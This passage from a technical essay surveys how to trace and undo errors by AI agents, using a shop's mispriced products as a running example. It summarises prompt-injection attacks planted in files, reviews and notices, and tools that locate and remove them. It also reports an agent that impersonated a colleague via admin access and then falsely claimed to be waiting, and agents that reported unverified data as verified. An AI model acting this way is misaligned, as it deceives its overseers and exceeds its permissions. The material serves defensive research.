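| Rule | Remove nothing, since the agent had permission and instructions to update prices | If a person had to approve bulk price changes and the agent skipped that step, remove all 40 writes |
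| Planted text | Remove nothing | If a hidden line in the spreadsheet pointed the agent to the wrong column, remove the model call that read it |
| Result | Remove the 12 wrong writes | If the spreadsheet itself was out of date, up to 40 writes could be wrong |
| Rejection | Depends on what the user sees | A user who sees a one-line summary may accept everything; one who sees 12 errors may want all 40 writes gone |

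Removing the 12 wrong writes is a different repair from removing the model call that caused them. Removing the call also removes the 28 correct prices, so the shop must either regenerate the update, which may come out differently, or copy the supplier's figures with ordinary code. Removing only the 12 writes keeps the correct prices but leaves the misreading in the agent's context, where it could cause errors in the next job in the same session.

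Software can check the rule standard most easily, because the rule exists before the action. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, so its deletion was bad by this standard even though a rollback reversed it. An agent's credentials alone are a poor guide to whether an action is bad. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The chat software allowed the renaming, but nothing in the task called for it, and the account kept its false name.

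Instructions can also be so vague that it is unclear whether an agent broke them. *SABER* (2025) reports an audit of τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, that found contradictory booking policies and a customer who wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had several on file. An agent that picks the wrong card has made a mistake, but it is hard to say which rule it broke.

The result standard requires something to compare the result with, and the shop can use the supplier's spreadsheet. But the standard can identify a harmful result without showing what caused it. The second agent's 3 quotes are wrong by this standard, although that agent looked up each price and reported it faithfully. If the shop removed those model calls and ran them again without first correcting the database, it would get 3 more wrong quotes.

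The rejection standard comes closest to what the shop's owner cares about, but it is the least stable. Suppose one of the 28 right prices raises the shop's best-selling product from $10 to $15. The owner may well refuse the new price and absorb the increase. That is a reasonable business decision, but the agent did what it was told, and Ben was not mistaken if he used the $15 price in a bundle. The owner needs to set a new price from now on, but nobody needs to revise the week's earlier work. The result standard is therefore the best place to start for an ordinary mistake like Monday's. The rule and planted-text standards matter more when the agent has accessed something it should not have, or when somebody else was directing it.

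### Finding where the error began

Once the shop knows that a result is wrong, it has to trace the error back to a step. Researchers call this failure attribution and test it on Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, in which a person has marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the transcripts to current models and counted how often each one named exactly the right step.

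| Model | Shorter runs (9 steps on average) | Longer runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

These results are a large improvement on the 14 percent that *Causal Agent Replay* cites as the best earlier score on the benchmark. On the longer runs, though, a repair that started from the step a model named would still start in the wrong place at least half the time. The ranking of the models means little because the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, which would mean Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the longer runs by a single run. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Opus 5 did it correctly in 82 percent of the longer runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the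 agents in these runs all used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer agents may fail in less obvious ways.

More careful methods help, but their accuracy is still too low. *FALAT* (2026), which traces the dependencies between steps instead of reading the transcript in order, reports 46.0 percent on the shorter runs and 29.1 percent on the longer ones, using weaker models than those in the table. On another collection, AgentErrata, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the right step in 2 to 4 percent of cases when asked directly, and in 28 to 31 percent when software first turned the run into a structured graph.

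Real jobs often run much longer than 29 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the root-cause step. Its own method, the best of six, found the exact root-cause step in 24.1 percent of runs using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 13 and 30 percent, depending on the method. One case closely resembles the shop's. An agent planning a trip mistook nightly lodging prices for the price of the whole two-night stay. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but did not correct the lodging total.

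People struggle with the task too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. So some of the models' apparent errors probably reflect disagreement about what counts as the root, which a better model would not resolve.

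Wang and colleagues identify one source of the dispute. They studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and looked for each failure's origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. The human labels in Who&When instead mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin came before the decisive step in 37 of the 88 runs, was the same step in 40, and came later in 11. Where it came earlier, the agents had usually written a wrong assumption into a plan or a list of facts, then acted on it at the decisive step. The median origin was 18 percent of the way through the run. Misread information took the longest to produce a visible failure, a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for facts that an agent had made up.

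A large caveat to these findings is that the annotator was a language model, Claude, and nobody has yet compared its records with independent human ones. It is somewhat reassuring that the records agreed with the older human labels to within one step in 59 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues also report that no run in their sample changed a shared system, so the study provides evidence about where errors start but not about how they spread into other people's work.

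One of their findings does not depend on the annotator, because it came from a plain text search. In 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21, the benchmark's labels assign the fault to an agent other than the one that crashed. A method that scores well on those runs may be learning to identify the wrong agent as at fault.

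If a repair starts too late, the wrong assumption stays in the plan and can cause the same failure again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the origin of the failure would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in 56 the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the agent would follow again. Starting too early discards sound work, though recorded replay can recover some of it.

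### Testing a suspect by running it again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues against diagnosing failures by reading finished transcripts, because a reader cannot tell a step that caused the failure from one that merely occurred alongside it. *DeFA* (2026) partly addresses this by asking, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. However, a model answers both questions by reading the transcript, without running the alternative.

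*Causal Agent Replay* reruns the agent from a suspect decision. The software keeps the recorded steps before that decision, has the same model make it again, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides on a refund it should not give, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose also that the model makes that bad decision in 60 percent of attempts. The recorded run went wrong, so its rate of bad outcomes is 100 percent.

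| Step decided afresh | Runs that end in a bad refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Deciding on the refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | None |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | None |

The lookup appears to matter only because repeating it also repeats the decision that follows. The method therefore picks the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome, which here is the decision to refund. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided by then.

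The method's result depends on how often the model makes the error as well as on what caused it, which makes the method awkward for the shop. If Monday's model would misread the column once in ten attempts, fresh attempts would nearly always give the right prices, and the method would correctly identify that model call as the cause. If the model would misread it 19 times in 20, fresh attempts would change almost nothing, and the method might not identify any cause. The cause would then be something the model consistently misreads, such as a confusing column heading. *Causal Agent Replay* can also replace a tool's result, so the shop could rename the heading and see whether the errors stop. That would help prevent the same errors in future, but the shop can correct the 12 prices without knowing why the model misread them.

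Some failures need two mistakes. If the shop had a checking step that failed to catch the wrong prices, the harm would require both the misreading and the failed check. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, which divide a joint result fairly among its contributors. In a test with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, it assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct values. All its tests used small artificial models with known answers. The method needs somebody to define a bad outcome in advance, so it cannot be used to choose between the four standards. It also does not handle tools with real side effects, so the shop would have to run it on a copy of the database with the email tool switched off.

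*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by making the proposed change and replaying the run, but acknowledges that a change that works may not be at the earliest cause. In the shop, a price check before Wednesday's emails would have kept all 3 customers from getting a wrong quote, but the error began on Monday.

### When somebody planted the error

The planted-text standard is easier to apply, because there is a definite piece of text to find. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for this text in data already known to be contaminated. The tool first splits the data wherever the meaning shifts sharply between neighbouring words. A detector model then reads from the beginning, adding pieces until it flags the text as contaminated. The last piece added probably holds part of the planted instruction, so the tool removes it and starts again. A small language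 model then looks for any data that the attacker supplied along with the instruction, by checking which pieces make the surrounding genuine text less predictable.

On a benchmark of seven known attacks, the overlap between the text the tool found and the text the attacker had planted was 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking agents, the overlap was 0.81 to 0.97. The lowest scores came from agents using Slack, where the tool missed about a quarter of the planted words. Removing the text it did find still cut the attack's success score there from 0.92 to 0.05.

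In another test, which is closer to a repair, Jia and colleagues hid an instruction across 3 reviews and mixed them with 7 genuine ones for each of 30 products. Under one attack, the tool wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine reviews and missed 2 percent of the planted ones. Under a second attack, it flagged no genuine reviews and missed 4 percent of the planted ones. Since every review has an author, an operator could use the result to find the attacker as well as to clean the data.

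If somebody had hidden a line in the supplier's spreadsheet, the shop could use such a tool to find and delete it. But the tool does not identify which of the agent's actions resulted from the line, so the shop would still have to trace them itself. In the shop's actual week, the spreadsheet was sound, so there was nothing for the tool to find.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both finding a planted instruction and recovering from it in *ELEPHANTAGENT*. Their system keeps a tamper-evident record of an agent's memory and tools after every query. In the test, an agent read a notice about a software package, to which an attacker had added a request that the agent include its current work in its next message. GPT-6 Astra then audited the record. It correctly flagged the third of five steps in all 10 attacked sessions and raised no alarm in 10 clean ones. It also succeeded in 10 further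 sessions where the attacker had altered a local copy of the notice. The system then restored the agent's state from the second step, in a median of 1.8 seconds.

This perfect score came under much easier conditions than those in Who&When or LongRCA Bench. Each history had five steps, every session contained the same attack, and the auditor's instructions told it to look for text that departed from the intended instructions. Even on this one attack, an auditor with 74 percent accuracy would score ten out of ten about once in twenty tries. Recovery also rolls back the agent's memory and tool settings, which discards any legitimate updates made after the chosen step. Jin and colleagues leave the user to reapply those updates.

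### Undoing an action when nobody is sure

Root-finding tools identify suspect actions without proving that they are bad, and the shop may have to act before it knows for certain. A sensible rule is to compare the expected harm of undoing a suspect action with the expected harm of leaving it in place.

```
undo if   expected harm left in place
          >  expected legitimate work lost  +  cost of the repair
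```

For a single action, let *p* be the probability that it was bad, *H* the harm it does if it was bad and stays, *W* the value lost if it was sound and somebody undoes it, and *C* the cost of undoing it. The rule becomes

```
p × H  >  (1 − p) × W  +  C
```

and the break-even probability is (*W* + *C*) / (*H* + *W*).

Suppose that on Thursday the shop knows some of the agent's prices are wrong but can't tell which, because nobody is sure how to read the spreadsheet and the supplier won't answer until Friday. Ana's correction stands, so 39 prices are in doubt, and the shop thinks each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. A wrong price costs $20 more over the day than the old price would. Restoring an old price costs $1 in labor, plus $5 if the new price was right.

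Leaving one price alone has an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 = $6. Undoing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × $5 + $1 = $4.50, so the shop should undo it. The break-even probability is ($5 + $1) / ($20 + $5), or 24 percent. The choice looks different when the shop compares whole repairs. In the table, Ana's 5 descriptions are worth $20 each, her correction is worth $5 and Ben's bundle is worth $40.

| Choice on Thursday | Expected harm left | Expected work lost | Cost of repair | Total |
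|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the prices alone | $234 | $0 | $0 | $234 |
| Return the 39 prices to their old values | $0 | $136.50 | $39 | $175.50 |
| Restore Monday's backup | $0 | $281.50 | $10 | $291.50 |
| Check each price for $2 and undo only the wrong ones | $0 | $0 | $89.70 | $89.70 |

This much doubt justifies undoing the price changes but not restoring the backup, which costs more than leaving the errors in place. These totals depend on invented figures. If a wrong price cost only $15 a day more than the old one, undoing the 39 price changes would cost exactly as much as leaving them.

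Checking is much better whenever it is possible, and it may take less work than the table shows. The 12 errors came from one misreading, so they probably have something in common, such as a product type or a page of the spreadsheet. A few checks could reveal which prices to suspect, and the shop could stop there. Delay weakens the case for checking, because each day the errors stay up, more quotes go out and more colleagues build on the wrong figures.

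The least certain number in the rule is *p*. A tool's benchmark score is a poor estimate of it, because the score was measured on other people's failed runs. If the shop used one anyway, a tool that named the right step about 24 percent of the time, like the best on LongRCA Bench, would be almost exactly at the break-even point in this example. The simple formula also doesn't account for the real error remaining in place when the wrong step is undone.

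### Who should judge

The agent that made the mistake is the easiest judge to consult but the worst placed to recognize the error. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, or 72 percent, the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When an agent did respond to a problem, it typically changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. An agent's report on its own work can still be a useful lead. If Monday's output names the column the agent used, somebody can check that column.

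A second model is not influenced by an earlier answer of its own. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that an independent model reading the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74 percent of the runs, compared with 33 percent for human review. These are opinions based on transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with a judge in place. The measured results suggest asking a second model narrow questions. GPT-6 Astra did well at looking for one kind of suspicious text, while strong models often failed to identify where a long run had gone wrong. For the shop, the useful question is whether each price matches the supplier's column, and ordinary code can check that once a person has identified the column.

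The user knows what the job was for but has limited time. The system in *SABER* asks for confirmation only before actions that change something, which made up 14 to 18 percent of the steps in its tests. For three models, each departure from the correct number of such actions cut the odds of success by at least 55 percent, while extra searches and lookups had far less effect. The confirmations came from simulated users, though, and real users may approve whatever appears. On Monday, a request to "update 40 prices from the supplier's spreadsheet" would have looked correct. To catch the error, the user would have needed to see the old and new prices side by side, perhaps with the largest changes first.

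Ana, the first person to notice a problem, corrected one wrong price on Wednesday and went back to work, because nothing on the page showed that an agent had written it along with 39 others. A note with that information and a way to report the error could have started the investigation a day earlier. Colleagues also judge from their own position, and a salesperson might report a correct price as wrong because it loses sales. When a colleague reports an error, somebody should therefore check the whole batch against the spreadsheet before anyone undoes the batch. The person who started the agent shouldn't be the only one with a say in which actions count as bad, since Ben and the customers bear some of the consequences.

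## Experiments that repair only the affected part of an agent's history

Five recent studies start with an agent whose history contains a known fault or an outdated instruction, and test ways to repair that history while saving as much of the remaining work as possible.

### Revoking poisoned memories

*Selective Revocation and Replay*, a paper self-published by Uyar in 2026, is the study closest to Retro. In its main scenario, an agent reads a file containing an attacker's instruction and saves a note about it in its long-term memory. In later sessions, the runtime loads the note and the agent follows the instruction, although the file is no longer in its context.

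Uyar's runtime stores with every memory a list of its parents, the earlier items from which the agent made it. An operator names the suspicious items, and the runtime does the following.

```
repair(suspicious items):
    revoke every saved memory made from them, directly or indirectly
    find the steps that wrote the revoked memories
    if the inputs of those steps can be cleaned:
        run only those steps again, on the cleaned inputs
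    else:
        restore an earlier checkpoint and rerun everything since
```

In one test, a travel assistant read a file that told it to look up reimbursement questions in a restricted document. The agent saved a note with that instruction and a harmless fact about which reimbursement tier applied. Revoking everything derived from the file would also have removed the fact. The runtime revoked four items and reran two memory-writing steps. Afterward, the agent correctly consulted the public policy and still remembered the fact.

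Uyar built eight tasks of four sessions each. The agent encounters the attack in the first session and gathers legitimate memories in the second. After the repair, the third session tests whether the attack still works, and the fourth tests what the agent remembers. Each task ran with two kinds of memory (separate entries that the agent retrieves when they seem relevant, or one running summary) and two kinds of attack (explicit or stealthy). Uyar applied six methods to each of the resulting 32 attacked histories, for 192 runs, and replaced the language model with fixed rules so that every run would repeat exactly. The table gives the results for explicit attacks.

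| Method | Attack still works | Legitimate memory kept | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the suspicious item | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear all memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke, but rerun nothing | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and rerun everything since | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

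The runs with no repair also used 8 calls, presumably for the follow-up sessions. If so, selective replay took 1 call for the repair itself, compared with 9 for rollback, and kept just as much.

The saving disappeared when the agent used running summaries. The runtime classified rerunning only the writing steps as unsafe and fell back to rollback every time. A summary blends everything the agent has read into one text, so the cause is probably shared context again. The stealthy attacks were a weak test of repair because they seldom persisted even without it.

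Uyar then tried a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the tasks with separate entries, three times each. The attack worked in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with a repair, and the repaired agents remembered everything the test asked about. But six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61 percent, and Uyar had chosen the two strongest settings. Trials with summaries were less stable.

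### Four premises

Uyar also sketches a proof that, if four premises hold, the repaired memory does not depend in any way on the items the runtime revoked.

1. All influence from one session to the next passes through saved items. The experiment made sure of this, because the agent had only two tools, one for searching documents and one for reading them. In the shop, a wrong price also travels through the database, the customers' inboxes and Ben's arithmetic.

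2. The record of parents is complete. If the runtime failed to record one parent, a poisoned memory could stay active and nobody would know.

3. The suspicious items include every true root. Naming too many is safe, although the runtime then revokes more and has more to rebuild. Uyar gave the runtime the right answer, usually a single malicious file.

4. Replay is deterministic, so the same clean inputs always produce the same memories. This was true of the fixed rules, but it is not true of most hosted models.

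The fourth premise, determinism, is stronger than the conclusion needs. When a model rewrites a memory from clean inputs, the wording may vary each time, but none of the variation comes from the attacker's file. Determinism matters for a different claim, that the repair will restore the same memories a clean run would have produced. A real model might leave out the reimbursement tier the second time, so its variability threatens the legitimate memories more than the removal of the attack.

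### Correcting the answer as well as the memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* presents a method that repairs both a faulty memory and any wrong answer it has already caused. The method follows the agent's log from the faulty memory to every claim, plan, tool call and later memory that cites it. It then checks which of these have other support, deletes the faulty memory, and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

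The support check serves the same purpose as Retro's predicates, which look for changed inputs, but it is less strict. It keeps any claim that cites at least one memory or tool result unaffected by the fault. A travel plan that sets a destination and a budget would pass even if the unaffected source covered only the destination.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They introduced four kinds of fault: corrupted values, outdated memories that should have been deleted, memories belonging to another user, and inaccurate summaries. Every method received the list of faulty memories. After each successful repair, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again to check whether the error returned.

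| Method | Right answer after the repair | Error came back, among those | Right and stayed right (approx.) | Model calls per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Ask a model to plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

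The fourth column is the share of right answers multiplied by the share that lasted. On that measure, the selective method does worse than the model-planned repair, and rerunning nearly everything does best of the four but takes about four times as many calls. Outdated memories caused most of the problems. The selective method gave the right answer in 94 percent of those cases, but the error came back in 78 percent of the ones it had repaired.

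This weakness may be particular to GPT-4o. With Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, errors came back in 9 and 6 percent of the cases repaired by the selective method, less often than with a model-planned repair. However, the selective method also gave fewer right answers initially, at 73 and 66 percent. Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark.

The experiment also provides little evidence about cleaning up memories that the agent derived from a faulty one. The method found 143 memories that might need cleanup, but the lenient support check cleared 141 of them. In practice, memory repair mostly meant deleting the items on the list and rerunning the steps that had written them.

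One case resembles the shop's. A corrupted memory gave store C's price for a product as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended store B at $66.95. The repair deleted the memory, ran the price-comparison tool again, and changed the recommendation to store C. All six alternative methods failed. The repair depended on a tool that still returned the right price, and the second agent had no such tool on Wednesday.

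The inaccurate summaries resemble Monday's mistake more closely, because in both the source was correct and the agent's version of it was wrong. The method recovered the right answer in 95 percent of the summary cases. But the researchers created the errors by editing the record of a correct run, so the model was repeating a step it had already done correctly. The shop's agent misread the column by itself and might well misread it again.

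### Removing one item from a running agent

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, try to make a running agent behave as if it had never seen a particular item, such as a home address that a user wants it to forget or an instruction hidden in a web page. They deal with the conversation, the agent's summaries and plans, and its cache, which stores the model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. The cache also preserves the unwanted item's influence.

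The goal of these experiments is Retro's ideal repaired state, applied to one agent. Let *Rₜ* be the state of the runtime after step *t*, *oₜ* the new input at that step, and *F* everything the model and its software do with them. Removing an item *z* from the inputs defines a second history.

```
what happened:    R_t  = F(R_(t−1),  o_t)
without z:        R′_t = F(R′_(t−1), o′_t)     where o′_t is o_t with z removed
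```

If *z* first appears at step *τ*, the two histories are identical up to step *τ* − 1, so the runtime can keep that part by cutting the cache back to that point. Every state from step *τ* on may depend on *z*, so in a session of *T* steps the runtime has to recompute *T* − *τ* + 1 states. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always recompute fewer. If each customer in the second agent's Wednesday session counts as a step, an exact repair has to recompute 25 of the 30 steps, which saves only five.

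The recomputation may repeat tool calls. For tools that only read, the runtime either reruns them on a saved copy of the environment or returns their recorded results. For tools that change something, it uses shadow execution, which works through the call during the replay without letting it take effect in the real world again. Each call carries an identifier, so the runtime can recognize one it has already carried out. Replaying Wednesday's session would therefore not email the customers twice.

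Recognizing a repeated call is harder when an agent rewrites its code after a failure. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld's simulated phone apps in which a block of the agent's code failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run, and two thirds of those 30 recoveries duplicated an effect. A check that compared the contents of calls would have matched all the harmful writes in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched writes that the task required.

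Yao and colleagues tested their method on 280 short sessions, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the saved memory of the item made no difference, and the agent still revealed or used it in 86 to 100 percent of sessions, depending on the test suite. Telling the agent to forget the item also failed under close questioning, as the agent always revealed it in response to at least one of six probes. After selective replay, the agent never revealed it.

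Another test measured the agent's choices rather than what it mentioned. The agent chose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn an earlier objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that company 32 percent of the time. When the researchers removed only the original statement of the objection, the agent still avoided the company 80 percent of the time, without ever giving the reason. After selective replay, the rate returned to 32 percent.

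Selective replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a restart from nothing. Most of that saving doesn't require selective replay, because a restart with an ordinary cache, which reuses the unchanged beginning of the conversation, recomputed only 202. Reducing that to 133 required identifying with certainty which later turns were unrelated to the item, and the researchers had designed half of those turns to be unrelated. When every later turn depended on the item, selective replay and the cached restart recomputed the same number of tokens.

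The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, that no effect has left the system since the item appeared, and that the inputs after that point are the ones the agent would have received anyway. In the shop, the last assumption would fail as soon as a customer answered a quote. If the sixth customer wrote back "At that price I'll take five", the replayed agent would receive that reply without having offered the price. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover cases where people would have sent different messages.

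### When the instructions change midway

Sometimes the user changes the request even though the agent has done nothing wrong. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime for agents that follow a workflow, a set of model and tool steps in which each step specifies the earlier results it needs. The runtime records which fields of the shared data each step read and which fields determined whether it ran. It also distinguishes reading one product's price from going through the whole list of products, because adding a product affects only the second.

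Suppose the shop's owner reduces the maximum discount while the second agent is working on a quote. The step that looked up the price never read the discount rule, so REVISE keeps its result. The step that writes the quote did read the rule, so REVISE cancels it if it is running and runs it again if it has finished. Steps waiting for the quote do not start until the new one is ready.

Before making each result final, REVISE checks again whether a later change has affected something the step read. It holds back the effects of tools until that check succeeds, so a change that comes in time can still stop them. The email, for example, would still be waiting when the owner's message arrived.

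On a ten-step application, REVISE needed an average of 4.4 model calls to recover from a change, compared with 7.8 for rerunning everything after the earliest affected step and 10 for a full restart. It saved only a little time because the affected steps still had to run one after another. Qi and colleagues checked 15,939 runs, all of which ended with the same result as restarting under the new instructions and left no outdated effects. Of those runs, 15,000 came from a load test.

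REVISE saves less work when its record of what each step read is incomplete. In another test, it redid 50 percent of the active work with a complete record, 82 percent with half of one, and all of it with none. With an incomplete record, it wastes effort instead of keeping outdated results, which is the right way to fail.

Qi and colleagues also looked for opportunities for this kind of repair in 5,825 recorded coding sessions. In 118 of them, a new message from the user was waiting while the agent was still working. The researchers read 30 of these messages closely and judged that 20 changed the instructions. Six of those 20 seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. The researchers did not choose the 30 messages to be representative, and they could not tell from the recordings whether the branches were independent.

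### Looking at what the agent changed

The fifth study, *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026), examines how agents that drift from their task affect the systems around them. A separate detector supplies the step where the trouble may have started. A small language model then works backward from that step, judging whether each one served the task. If a step did not, the model lists the changes it successfully made, looks up the documentation of the apps involved, and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible. The model stops after finding several steps in a row that served the task.

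If the stray steps only read things, the system returns the agent's conversation to the point before them. If they changed anything, it writes a report and hands the case to a person. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave reversing the changes to future work.

The recovery method was tested on 40 AppWorld tasks, with a malicious instruction inserted into the conversation of an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent met 35.3 percent of the goals without the instruction and none with it. Recovery raised the figure to 27.5 percent with the small model and 32.5 percent with GPT-4o. These tests covered only cases in which the agent had changed nothing. The sorting of changes into reversible and irreversible was tested much less rigorously. Another model graded the small model's answers and gave them an average of 0.78 out of 1.

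This system would probably have missed Monday's error, because it checks for steps that do not serve the task, and the user had asked the agent to update the prices.

### A clean history and a wrong database

Repairing an agent's context without undoing its changes to the outside world can make things worse. Zhuang and colleagues saw this when they rewound an agent's context but not its files. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect more closely in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze 319 runs just after an agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history in different ways while leaving the wrong value in place, and let another model continue. They measured how many of the next few values that model got right.

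| What the history contained | Values right |
|---|---|
| The original record, error included | 50% |
| A false record in which the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a truthful note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

Although both contained the right value, the false record hurt and the truthful note helped. The two edits also differ in where the value appears and who seems to have supplied it, so the experiment does not prove that the falsehood itself caused the harm.

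In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the apps' database as well as the history. When a change was missing from the database, agents completed 28 percent of tasks if the history recorded the change as successful and 45 percent if it recorded a failure. When the change was present, they completed 49 percent if the history recorded success and 38 percent if it recorded a failure.

For the shop, this means repairing the database before the agents' memories, or at least at the same time. Until somebody corrects the 11 prices, an agent that continues from Monday's session is better off with the original record and a note that the update misread a column.

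### Other people in the same system

The table sets the five studies side by side. They mainly repair the agent's own memory and its own unfinished work.

| Study | What it repairs | Who names the root | Tools with outside effects | Other people changing the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyar | Saved memories and summaries | The researcher, usually as one malicious file | None; the tools only read | No |
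| *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* | Saved memories and the last answer | The researchers, as a list of faulty memories | Assumes that someone can reset or compensate for them | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Context, cache, summaries and plans | Whoever asks the agent to forget the item | Shadow execution; assumes that no effect has left | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Work in progress | The user, by changing an instruction | Held back until a final check | Only the user's new instructions |
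| El Hamraoui and colleagues | The agent's conversation | A detector, which gives a suspected step | Listed but not reversed; a person takes over | No |

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that, unlike the five above, has to find the root from a bad outcome alone. It replaces one step at a time and tests whether the run then succeeds. It reruns every step after the one it replaces, so it loses the savings that selective repair is meant to provide. Like AgentRewind, it also needs a program that checks whether a run succeeded.

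Most work on repairing the world outside the agent has taken a different approach. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, 50 tasks that test whether an agent can recover from a harmful state on a computer. Its agent proposes several recovery plans, and a model trained on people's preferences chooses among them. The agent then acts from the damaged state instead of rerunning the affected part of its history. Wang and colleagues compared several recovery runtimes from 2026, including REVISE, and concluded that all of them still leave someone to deal with effects that have reached outside services.

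Searches of research preprints found no experiment testing whether a selective repair preserves the work people did in the same system after an agent's mistake, though companies may have run unpublished tests. The nearest published test is Zeng and Zhong (2026), which uses *Cassette-Editor*, a video editor in which a person and an agent share one project and one change history. To undo an old change, the agent reads the project as it stood before that change and writes the old values into the current version, so later edits stay in place.

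Zeng and Zhong tested the editor with 31 requests, 4 of which asked the agent to reverse one earlier change while keeping later ones. The system passed 92 of 93 trials overall, so at most one reversal trial failed. But the researchers prepared the projects and requests themselves, and the editor blocks a person's changes while the agent is working.

The same method would let the shop correct Monday's prices without touching Ana's descriptions, but it would not correct the total for Ben's bundle. The video editor can move a title when somebody shortens the clip beneath it because the project records which clip the title belongs to, but the shop doesn't record which prices Ben's total came from.

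## Keeping what people did after the agent's mistake

Retro's method assumes that software can separate other people's later work from the harm. In the shop, whether it can do so depends on how each piece of work relates to a wrong price. Suppose the 40 products the agent updated on Monday include a lamp, a mug and a light bulb, and Ben's bundle consists of the lamp and the bulb.

| Item | Monday morning | After the agent's update | Supplier's figure | Thursday |
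|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp price | $30 | $36 (wrong) | $33 | $36 |
| Lamp description | Old text | Old text | None | Ana's new text |
| Mug price | $10 | $12 (wrong) | $14 | $15, typed in by Ana |
| Bulb price | $3 | $4 (right) | $4 | $4 |
| Bundle price | None | None | None | $40, typed in by Ben |

### Four kinds of later work

Ana changed the lamp's description and the agent changed its price, so a repair can correct the price and keep her text. The record has to separate these changes. Many web forms send back every field of a product when somebody clicks "Save", so the log may show Ana writing both the description and the $36 price. A repair that repeated her write, as Retro's loop does, would bring back the wrong price. The software has to compare what the form loaded with what it saved, and count only the differences as Ana's work.

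Her price for the mug overlaps with the error because she and the agent wrote to the same field. The supplier's figure is $14 and hers is $15. She may have copied $15 from an old catalogue or wanted a higher margin. The log records her change but not the reason for it.

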